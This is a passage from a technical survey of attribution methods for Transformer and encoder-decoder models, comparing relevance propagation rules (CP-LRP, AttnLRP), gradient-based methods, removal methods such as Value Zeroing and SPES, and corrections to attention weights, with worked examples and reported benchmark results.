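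Achtibat and colleagues object to this treatment of the softmax. A match score is a sum of products, and the original rule divides by that sum one step further back. If the score is 0 but has relevance to pass on, the result explodes. When they tried this treatment on LLaMa 2, a decoder-only language model, they got relevances between about $-10^{15}$ and $10^{15}$, while their own method stayed between −4 and 4. However, they combined the equal division of the constant with their own rules for all the other layers. Voita and colleagues' positive-only rule has different denominators, so the explosion doesn't show what Voita and colleagues' full method would have done. Achtibat and colleagues say they left that method out of their main experiments because it was unstable in preliminary ones. They also argue that it doubles relevance in the product of weights and values. Rescaling the final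 scores to add up to 1 would hide such a doubling without necessarily restoring the right proportions.

Relevance starts at the logit of the model's top-ranked token and moves down through the decoder. Each decoder layer has a cross-attention step, which passes some of the relevance to the encoder. The relevance left at the bottom of the decoder belongs to the prefix tokens. The algorithm then adds up the relevance that all the decoder layers passed to the encoder and propagates it down through the encoder layers to the source tokens. The total inside the decoder shrinks from layer to layer, but the relevance of the source and prefix tokens together should still add up to the logit.

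### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues take a more radical approach, later named CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. They first ask why gradient × input fails in attention. In our example it gives the values 1.5 and 1.0, but it also gives the query and the keys −0.41 each, so the total is 1.68 instead of 2.5. They find that, in general, the error depends on the covariance between the match scores and the vectors that the attention step averages. The covariance is negative here because the position with the higher match score has the lower value. The scores and vectors are likely to covary in a real model too, because the same hidden states produce both.

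Their solution is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The attention step then becomes an ordinary linear layer:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i \, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} \, p_{i'j}} \, R(y_j)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the weight that output $j$ places on input $i$. The values in our example get 1.5 and 1.0, and the match scores, query and keys get nothing. Ali and colleagues treat the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant too. In code, this takes a call to `detach()` in each place, which stops gradients from flowing through, followed by ordinary gradient × input. It costs no more than gradient × input does, and usually less.

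They tested this on nine classification datasets, covering film reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. In one test on text, they began with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the original tokens in order of relevance. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so a higher number means that the method found useful words sooner. These are the results for two sets of film reviews:

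| Method | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| Normalisation held constant | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both held constant | 0.939 | 0.908 |

The combination did best on all nine datasets, but most of the improvement came from the change to layer normalisation. Holding only the attention weights constant made the IMDB score slightly worse and barely changed the SST-2 score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relevance propagation must deal with normalisation, but much weaker evidence that attention weights should receive no relevance.

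Treating the weights as constants has the same drawback that Arras and colleagues' signal rule had in the moneybag game. The scores show what the attention step carried forward but not why it attended where it did. Ali and colleagues cite the work on LSTMs to support their rule.

The name CP-LRP can also refer to different calculations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the usual step of passing relevance through the activation functions of the feed-forward networks.

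### Splitting relevance between weights and values

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives the attention weights a share. Its rule for products splits each term in half between the weight and the value. This is the equal split that the previous section applied to gates. Achtibat and colleagues justify it with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint payoff and gives equal shares to interchangeable contributors. For an attention weight $A_{ji}$, values $V_{ip}$ and outputs $O_{jp}$, the rule is

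$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon} \, R(O_{jp})$$

and the rule for the values has the same form, but sums over $j$. In our example the values get 0.75 and 0.5. So do the weights, which makes 1.25 on each side and 2.5 in total.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. Like Voita and colleagues, Achtibat and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, but they don't divide the constant among the inputs. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th output of the softmax and $x_i$ its $i$-th input, they get

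$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

The first match score gets 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.25), or about −0.21. The second gets 0, because its value is 0. The negative sign makes sense, since a higher first score would shift weight towards the smaller value and lower the output.

The weights had a relevance of 1.25, though, and the match scores received only −0.21 of it. The other 1.46 goes to what the AttnLRP paper calls a hidden bias term, which contains the constant part of the expansion and the approximation error. Achtibat and colleagues regard this relevance as "preserved, rather than lost", because Bach and colleagues had treated biases as extra neurons with their own relevance. They argue that the softmax has something like a bias, since it returns equal weights when all its inputs are zero. This is reasonable, but in this example 58% of the output's relevance goes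 to a term that belongs to no word, so the scores on a heat map would add up to 1.04 instead of 2.5.

The halving also compounds across layers. If information reaches the output through the values of six successive attention layers, AttnLRP assigns that path one sixty-fourth of the relevance that CP-LRP does. The attention weights may return some relevance to the same words through the queries and keys, but not necessarily the same amount.

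For layer normalisation, AttnLRP passes relevance through the division unchanged, much as CP-LRP does. Ali and colleagues introduced this rule as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues later derived it from a Taylor expansion around zero.

"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" compared the methods by replacing the vectors of input tokens with zeros, once from the most relevant token down and once from the least relevant up. With a good method, the predicted logit should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two curves. On LLaMa 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50 for film reviews and 10.93 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, while CP-LRP scored 1.72 and 7.85. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored −0.64 and −3.49, worse than a random order.

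Only about half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP came from attention. Changing the attention rules alone raised the scores to 2.09 and 9.49. The rest of the lead came from the feed-forward layers, where LLaMa 2 multiplies two values and CP-LRP again treats one of them as constant. The original Transformer has no such multiplication in its feed-forward layers, so the difference should be smaller for that model.

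AttnLRP takes about two forward passes and one backward pass when the software recomputes intermediate results to save memory, so on long texts it is much faster than computing leave-one-out scores. But it uses more memory. For the largest LLaMa 2 model with its full context of 4,096 tokens, it needed more memory than a machine with four 40-gigabyte GPUs could supply.

### Relevance for word positions

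Attention has no built-in sense of word order, so a Transformer needs separate information about positions. The original model adds a fixed vector of sine and cosine values to each word's vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier forms of LRP for Transformers give this information no score of its own. They redefine the input as pairs of a token and its position. Where a model adds the word vector $E_i$ to the position vector $P_i$, the original rule for sums divides the relevance $R(z_i)$ of the result:

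$$R(P_i) = P_i \, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}$$

If one component of the word vector is 3 and the matching component of the position vector is 1, the position gets a quarter of that component's relevance. Without this step, a method can either stop at the sum, as Ali and colleagues did, or drop the position's share. Stopping at the sum leaves the position's effect hidden in the word's score, and dropping the position's share breaks conservation.

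Many newer models use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys of each attention layer by an angle that depends on the position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. This only works with a method like AttnLRP, because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. Bakish and colleagues collect position relevance separately at each layer, then add it to the word's relevance, counting only the positive numbers. As a result, the final scores can't show evidence against a prediction and no longer add up to the explained quantity.

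The gains over AttnLRP are mostly small. When tokens were restored, the area under the curve rose from 0.779 to 0.796 for LLaMa 2 on film reviews, and from 0.559 to 0.562 for LLaMa 3 on next-word prediction. Bakish and colleagues say their method did better on every measure for the three models they trained on film reviews, but their table shows that AttnLRP had a slightly lower error on Tiny-LLaMA in the test that removes tokens (4.030 against 4.082). They also quote a 51% reduction in error for Tiny-LLaMA in the other test, but that number matches a variant that scores positions alone, and the figures for the full method give 39%. On image classifiers, the full method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the tests that removed the most relevant parts first.

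Scoring only the positions did nearly as well as AttnLRP in most of the text experiments. Position may matter a lot to these models, but position relevance may also partly reflect which words the model attended to, because in a rotary model it passes through the same queries and keys as the words do.

### Automatic rules

Each new architecture so far has required someone to work out where to apply which rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which instead works on the computation graph, the record of basic operations that software such as PyTorch keeps to compute gradients. After an ordinary forward pass, DynamicLRP labels each node with the information the method needs, such as the node's neighbours and place in the order. It then moves backward from the output, and a node normally passes on relevance once it has received all the relevance due to it.

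Sometimes the algorithm has to defer this step, so it sends back a "promise" instead of a number. Each node the promise passes through adds two functions for the algorithm to run later, one that repeats the node's forward computation and one that distributes the node's relevance.

This removes much of the work of writing LRP code for each model, but someone still has to choose the rule for each type of operation, including whether an attention weight should receive half the relevance or none. A method that goes operation by operation also depends on how the programmer wrote those operations.

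### Same function, different scores

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that this dependence affects AttnLRP. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. It can multiply 2 by 3 first, or it can multiply 3 by 4 first. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product in half, so the results are as follows:

| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
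|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The brackets don't change the output, but they determine whether the 2 or the 4 looks twice as important as each of the other numbers. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. Leave-one-out scores satisfy this requirement automatically because they use only inputs and outputs. Achtibat and colleagues also give a version of their rule for products of any number of factors. If the network multiplied all three numbers in one operation, that version would give a third answer of 8 each.

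To test this in a trained network, You et al. built two small classifiers of handwritten digits that used attention without softmax. This kind of attention gives the same result whether the model multiplies the queries by the keys first or the keys by the values first, and each network used a different order. The networks had the same weights and were right 85% of the time, but AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither set of scores was good by that measure.

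Invariance alone isn't enough, either. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave identical scores for the two networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores.

An ordinary Transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order, so the digit experiment doesn't carry over directly, as You and colleagues acknowledge. But the softmax rule is open to a similar objection. Adding the same number to every match score never changes the attention weights, and a network can do this by adding the same vector to every key. If we subtract ln 3 from both scores in our attention example, they become 0 and −1.10. The weights are still 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is still 2.5, but AttnLRP now gives 0 to the first score and −0.21 to the second, where before it gave −0.21 to the first and 0 to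 the second. CP-LRP avoids this particular problem because it gives match scores no relevance.

### Leave-one-out scores against deletion tests

You and colleagues went on to compare AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, a Transformer with an encoder and no decoder, trained to classify film reviews. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time so that the model couldn't attend to it, then measured how well each method's scores correlated with them. They also removed tokens from the most and from the least relevant end, and took the difference between the two results as a deletion score. Higher is better in every column:

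| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out scores far better than AttnLRP did on SST's short reviews, but there was almost no difference between the two methods on the longer IMDB reviews. You et al. suggest that this is because words in long texts are more correlated with one another.

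AttnLRP's weaker result on SST has been attributed to its softmax rule. One reason is that the softmax gives equal weights by default, and the rule can wrongly count these as evidence about the input. Another is that a linear approximation describes only small changes, while removing a token is a large one. When the match scores are high but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal, and the approximation gives little information about the effect of removing one of the scores.

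If the softmax rule is at fault, switching it off in some layers should help. It did on SST, particularly in the second half of the network. Treating the weights as constants in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than doing so in all twelve. You and colleagues conclude that the problem is concentrated in the middle and later layers, but their IMDB results don't fit this well. Switching the rule off in the last two layers lowered the correlation on IMDB from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from switching it off in the first seven to nine layers.

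These findings seem to contradict Achtibat and colleagues, whose deletion tests clearly favoured AttnLRP. The models differ, and so do the ways of removing tokens. LLaMa 2 has the extra multiplications in its feed-forward layers that account for about half of AttnLRP's lead there, and BERT doesn't. The tests also ask for different things. A deletion test depends only on the order of the scores and removes many tokens together, while the correlation depends on the sizes of the scores and removes one token at a time. If two words each suffice for a prediction, removing either one changes little, so both get low leave-one-out scores, but removing both changes a lot. This may be why ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores did worse in the deletion tests than either form of LRP. (On IMDB the deletion test also removed blocks of 16 tokens, which puts scores for single tokens at a disadvantage.)

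The leave-one-out score also depends on how we remove a position. If we set the first value in our attention example to zero, the output falls by 1.5, which matches the position's CP-LRP score. If we mask the first position instead, as You and colleagues did, all the attention moves to the second position and the output rises from 2.5 to 4. The leave-one-out score is then −1.5, whereas CP-LRP still gives the first position 1.5 and AttnLRP gives it 0.65, even after counting its key. When relevance scores do correlate highly with masking, that is therefore an empirical result about a particular model, and the rules don't guarantee it.

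### What this means for encoder-decoder models

Most of these tests didn't involve a sequence-to-sequence model:

| Work | Encoder-decoder models | Other models | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | English-to-French Transformer | None | Analysis of source and prefix shares |
| Ali and colleagues | None | Text classifiers, graph Transformers | Adding and removing inputs |
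| Achtibat and colleagues | Flan-T5-XL | LLaMa 2, Mixtral, image classifiers | Deletion and insertion for LLaMa 2 and images; answer location for Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral |
| Bakish and colleagues | None | LLaMa models, image classifiers | Adding and removing inputs; image segmentation |
| You and colleagues | None | BERT, small digit classifiers | Leave-one-out correlation and deletion |

The one direct comparison on an encoder-decoder used Flan-T5-XL to answer questions about a passage. Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the token each method rated most relevant lay inside the answer people had marked in the passage. It did in 94% of cases for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP. A method that weights attention by its gradient also reached 94%, though it highlighted far more of the surrounding text. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this is a test of plausibility. A model might use other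 parts of the passage to find the answer, and a faithful method would then have to highlight those too.

The lack of a faithfulness test matters because the choice of rule has a larger effect in cross-attention, where the values and keys come from the encoder and the query comes from the decoder. If our attention step is a cross-attention step, CP-LRP sends all 2.5 units of relevance to the encoder. AttnLRP sends 1.25 to the encoder through the values and splits the −0.21 from the match scores equally between the keys and the query. The encoder then gets 1.15 in total, the decoder gets −0.10, and the hidden bias term gets the remaining 1.46. With CP-LRP, the prefix can get relevance through other routes, such as residual connections and the decoder's self-attention, but never for directing cross-attention to a particular source word. Any figure for how much a translation model relied on its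 source therefore depends partly on the rule used to calculate it.

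## What do gradient and removal methods measure instead?

Most gradient and removal methods measure only how the explained quantity responds to changes in the input. Gradient methods use very small changes, and removal methods take something away. Unlike relevance propagation, these methods don't need a rule for every kind of operation in the network, so their scores don't depend on such rules. But they involve other choices, such as what should replace a missing word.

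### Slopes

The simplest gradient method is saliency, which began in image classification. It measures the slope of the explained quantity $q$ with respect to each component $x_i$ of a word's vector. Gradient × input multiplies this slope by the component's value:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i}, \qquad (\text{gradient} \times \text{input})_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i}$$

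One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every source and prefix word at once.

Saliency measures sensitivity: a slope of 2 means that raising the component by 0.01 would raise $q$ by about 0.02, whatever the component's current value. Gradient × input estimates the component's contribution by approximating how much $q$ would fall if the component dropped to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that this is a first-order Taylor approximation with zero as the baseline.

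The same calculation works on a hidden state, where it is called layer gradient × activation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues apply it to the encoder's last layer because the decoder attends to those states. The resulting scores are for encoder states, which mix information from several words, so they are as hard to assign to individual words as attention weights are.

Sarti and colleagues used this method on GPT-2, a decoder-only language model, to find the layers that matter when it recalls facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Averaged over 1,000 statements, their results closely matched those of an earlier study that corrupted the subject's word vectors and then restored hidden states at different layers. The gradient version needed only one forward and one backward pass, but it lacks the causal guarantees that come from changing the states.

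### When the slope is zero

A slope at one point can miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so saliency and gradient × input both give $x$ a score of 0. But setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A translation model's probability flattens in a similar way when the model is almost certain of a token.

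Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial q\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of points. Four points are enough here, because the slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which have the correct average. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number at 20 to 300, and the amount of computation grows with the number of points.

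The scores add up to the difference between $q$ at the input and $q$ at the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness resembles conservation, except that the total is relative to a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using word vectors of zeros as the baseline and checking that the model's output for it is close to zero. A translation model is never trained on such a sentence, so some of the slopes describe its behaviour on very unusual inputs.

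Attributions also depend on the path taken from the baseline to the actual input. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, gives the first input all the credit. Switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but they argued that only the straight path always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, though the method is unique under other sets of axioms. Such proofs don't guarantee agreement with removal, as the negative correlation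 in You and colleagues' digit experiment showed.

### DeepLIFT and products

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* presents DeepLIFT, which also uses a baseline but doesn't follow a path. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, then replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. In the saturated example, the ratio is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, which again gives $x$ a score of 1. This takes one extra forward pass instead of dozens of gradient calculations.

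The drawback is that these ratios don't obey the chain rule, which makes ordinary gradients independent of how a network breaks up its calculation. DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance, as AttnLRP does. Products cause further trouble. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results on recurrent networks that multiply values, and uses this function as an illustration:

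$$h(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

If $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 1, the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are as follows:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, with the ordinary slope for the multiplication | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |

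Only integrated gradients gives attributions that add up exactly to the output. But its 3-to-1 split between the two inputs reflects the path taken from the baseline, since removing either input reduces the output to zero.

### When gradient × input equals relevance propagation

In the earlier two-layer example, the slopes of the output with respect to the two inputs are 5 and 0. Multiplying them by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 5 and 0, the same scores as relevance propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains why. If the relevance of each neuron $j$ is its value $z_j$ times its slope $g_j$, the original rule without a stabiliser gives

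$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, z_j g_j = z_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = z_i g_i$$

The denominator in relevance propagation cancels, so gradient × input gives the same result without needing a stabiliser. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that ReLUs preserve this equality, because an active ReLU has a slope of 1 and an inactive one passes on nothing. The equality also requires the denominators to include the biases.

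Relevance propagation also misses the contribution of $x$ in the saturated example. The ReLU outputs 0, so the original rule credits the whole output to the constant 1 and gives $x$ nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues say that relevance propagation avoids this problem by using a baseline, but the original rule doesn't do so here.

A sigmoid breaks the equality. For the neuron with inputs of 2 and −1.99, relevance propagation gave 100 and −99.5. The sigmoid's slope at that point is about 0.25, so gradient × input gives about 0.5 and −0.5. These sizes are far more reasonable, but they sum to almost zero, while the neuron's output is about 0.5. In a Transformer, attention and layer normalisation also break the equality, so Ali and colleagues hold parts of both constant.

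### Removing words

The prediction difference is the leave-one-out score computed on the output token's probability. It measures the effect of removing an input token entirely, so it doesn't rely on the slope staying constant. In an example from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), BERT had to predict either "were" or "is". Replacing the subject, "pictures", with an unknown-word token lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. Gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", a singular noun that should not affect the verb.

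For one output token, removal takes more computation than a gradient because each source word needs its own run. For a full map covering every output token, removal still needs only one run per source word, because a Transformer can recompute the probabilities of every token in a finished translation in one forward pass. Gradients need a separate backward pass for each output token. If the source and translation both have 20 words, removal takes 20 extra forward passes, gradient × input takes 20 backward passes, and integrated gradients takes between 400 and 6,000 gradient calculations.

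### Explaining a translator from its translations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, use neither gradients nor probabilities. Their method needs only the ability to submit sentences and read the results:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that encodes a sentence as a random vector and decodes it again, generates variants of the source.
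2. The system translates each variant.
3. For each token $y_j$ of the original output, a logistic regression predicts whether it appears in a new translation, based on which of the original source words are still there.
4. The regression coefficients become the links of a graph between source and output words. An algorithm divides the graph into groups, cutting as little link weight as possible and allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients.

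The regression in the third step is

$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^T \phi(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the variant, $\tilde{y}$ its translation, $\sigma$ the sigmoid and $\phi(\tilde{x})$ a list of ones and zeros for the original words that are present or missing. The coefficients $\theta_j$ are the attribution scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the method to Microsoft's Azure translator, a neural model and a human translator, with 100 variants of each sentence.

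In their most convincing test, they planted a known error. They took about 6,000 English-French pairs with informal French, added "However" to the start of the English, and trained a model on these and a million pairs without the word. The model then translated "However, you might think this is good" with the informal "tu". The method linked "However" strongly to "tu" and "peux" (can), and removing "However" made the model switch to the formal register.

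They also tested the method on a pronunciation dictionary, where its alignment error rate was only about ten points above that of an alignment system trained on the full dictionary. But the variants in that test were real words with similar spellings, so the result is little evidence of how well the autoencoder works. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the autoencoder produced "Students said they looked forward to his period" but also "What having they: visit to his language?" If the autoencoder tends to change two words together, their separate effects will be hard to estimate by regression.

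### Value Zeroing

Removing a word from the input of a Transformer layer also changes the queries and keys, so the attention weights shift. Value Zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced, prevents this. It sets only the value vector of token $j$ to zero at one layer, recomputes the layer's output for token $i$, and measures the cosine distance between the new hidden state and the original:

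$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Suppose the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the values are (2, 0) and (0, 4). Ignoring the rest of the layer, the output is (1.5, 1). Removing the first value changes the output to (0, 1), a cosine distance of 0.45 from the original. Removing the second instead changes it to (1.5, 0), a cosine distance of 0.17. In practice, the recomputation also includes the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward network, which attention weights leave out. The method recomputes each layer once for every token removed.

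The method explains a hidden state, so its score doesn't show which output token a word made more likely. Cosine distance also ignores the vector's length, so a change that halved every number in the state would score zero. Like CP-LRP, the method ignores a word's effect on the attention weights at that layer.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combined the scores across BERT's layers and compared them with prediction differences. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the pretrained model and 0.31 after fine-tuning. Both were the highest of any method tested but still modest. Combined attention weights had correlations of −0.10 and −0.07.

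All the models in these tests were encoders. Nourbakhsh and colleagues have since applied Value Zeroing to translation models, averaging the scores over layers. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) rescales the scores to add up to one, like attention weights. Rescaling hides how much the hidden state changed overall, so a layer where context hardly matters can look the same as one where it matters a lot.

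### SPES

A speech model usually receives a spectrogram, a grid of the energy at each time and frequency, so there are no words to remove. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) groups neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches at three levels of detail. Each run masks about half the patches at random by setting them to the average energy. The paper's models were trained with similar masking, so these inputs are less unusual for them than a sentence of zero vectors is for a text model.

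The explained quantity is the whole probability distribution over next tokens. SPES measures the change in it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A cell's score is the average divergence over the runs that masked it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_n r_n (1 - M_n)}{\sum_n (1 - M_n)}$$

Here $r_n$ is the divergence in run $n$, and the mask $M_n$ is 0 for masked cells and 1 for all others. The same procedure with zeroed word vectors gives a separate map for the prefix.

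Masking random combinations of patches can reveal redundant evidence that leave-one-out scores miss. Suppose the model can recognise a word from either of two patches, and masking both causes a change of 1. Each patch's score is the average change over the runs that mask it. With half of all patches masked at random, each of the two patches scores 0.5, because the other is also masked in half of those runs. An irrelevant patch still scores 0.25, because both useful patches are masked in a quarter of the runs, so only the differences between scores are informative.

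KL divergence is never negative, so evidence against the chosen token also gets a positive score. KL divergence still worked better than the change in the token's own probability. Fucci and colleagues tested this in English-to-German translation by removing the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram. The area under the curve of translation quality was 2.34 with KL divergence and 4.76 without it, where lower is better.

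They also give each map the same mean and spread, then rescale the two maps together. The joint rescaling is meant to make the scores reflect the relative importance of speech and prefix, but the first step discards information about which input had the larger overall effect.

SPES uses 20,000 masked spectrograms and 2,000 masked prefixes, and its running time grows with the square of the recording's length. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) uses SPES maps to judge how much cross-attention explains.

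### One map per output token

For sequence-to-sequence models, attribution methods produce a separate map for each output token, and most hold the prefix fixed at each step. Their scores therefore measure a source word's direct effect at that step and leave out any effect it had by changing earlier output words. In the planted-error example, the French verb "peux" has to agree with "tu". If "tu" is already in the prefix, removing "However" may have little effect on the probability of "peux". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method lets the whole translation change, so it measures a source word's effect on the translation as a whole, and it found a strong link between "However" and "peux".

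Researchers must also choose which translation to explain. Explaining the model's own output can help show why it made an error. Explaining a human reference translation shows what supported or opposed each word in it, including words the model gave a low probability. Sarti and colleagues warn that forcing a model to produce a given text has limitations when that text differs greatly from what the model would write. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compute scores for both the model's output and the reference.

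### From a vector to one score

To merge the scores of a word vector's components into one score per word, researchers usually either add them or take the length of the vector they form, known as its L2 norm. The two choices can lead to very different conclusions:

| Scores of the components | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| −1 and −1 | −2 | 1.41 |

The norm can't distinguish a word that supported the output from one that opposed it, can rank a word whose effects cancel out above both, and breaks completeness. The sum avoids these problems for gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The norm makes more sense for saliency, where it is the fastest rate at which a small shift in the word's vector could change the explained quantity.

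Nourbakhsh and colleagues nevertheless use the norm for all their gradient methods, because it always gave better results than averaging in their experiments. They then rescale each output token's scores to run from 0 to 1, so some source word always scores 1, even if the model's choice of token depended almost entirely on the prefix.

### Inseq

Sarti and colleagues' Inseq library is a common way to run these methods on text models. Version 0.4.0, described in their 2023 paper, works with encoder-decoder and decoder-only models from the Transformers library. It offers saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, attention weights and two removal methods, but not relevance propagation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' 2026 study also used Inseq for Value Zeroing, which isn't in the 2023 list. The library can explain a logit, a probability or the difference between two candidates,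 and can combine the scores of word pieces such as "Expl" and "anation". Version 0.4.0 has no tests of faithfulness, and Sarti and colleagues advise against using its explanations in high-risk settings.

One of their own studies shows how much the choice of method can matter. They used a model to translate the Turkish sentence "O bir ..." into English with 49 occupations. The pronoun "o" has no gender, but the model translated it as "she" only five times. They then tested whether the occupation word had a higher attribution score for the English pronoun when the occupation's US workforce was more unequal by gender. The rank correlation was 0.25 for saliency and 0.22 for gradient × input, both statistically significant. For integrated gradients it was 0.09 and not significant, so a researcher who used only that method would have found no clear evidence of a link.

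## Why does an attention weight differ from a contribution, and can it be corrected?

Most gradient and removal methods compute their scores from scratch rather than from the attention weights. Other methods start from the weights and apply a correction. Each correction addresses only some of the reasons a weight differs from a contribution.

### From weights to contributions

Suppose one attention step gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two positions whose values are 0.1 and 2.0. The positions contribute 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40, so the position with the smaller weight supplies 83% of the output of 0.48.

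Value vectors differ in length in real models too. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors that BERT's attention heads average. Within a head, the standard deviation of their lengths was typically 22% of the mean. Excluding punctuation and special tokens, a word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its vector length and 0.28 with its attention weight. A map of the weights therefore misses most of the difference between common and rare words.

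Attention weights also differ from contributions because residual connections add the attention output to the existing hidden state. If the attending position's hidden state was 1.5 and attention adds 0.48, the result is 1.98. Attention supplied only 24% of this, and the position with a weight of 0.8 supplied 4%.

The state at each position can also mix information from several words. Suppose the state at the first position comes entirely from the first word, but the state at the second position comes 40% from the first word and 60% from the second. The first word then supplies 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24 of the attention output, and the second word also supplies 0.24. Context mixing has turned a 17% to 83% split between positions into an even split between words. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimated that in a six-layer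 German-to-English model, an average of 41% of each final encoder state came from the token at the same position and the rest from other positions.

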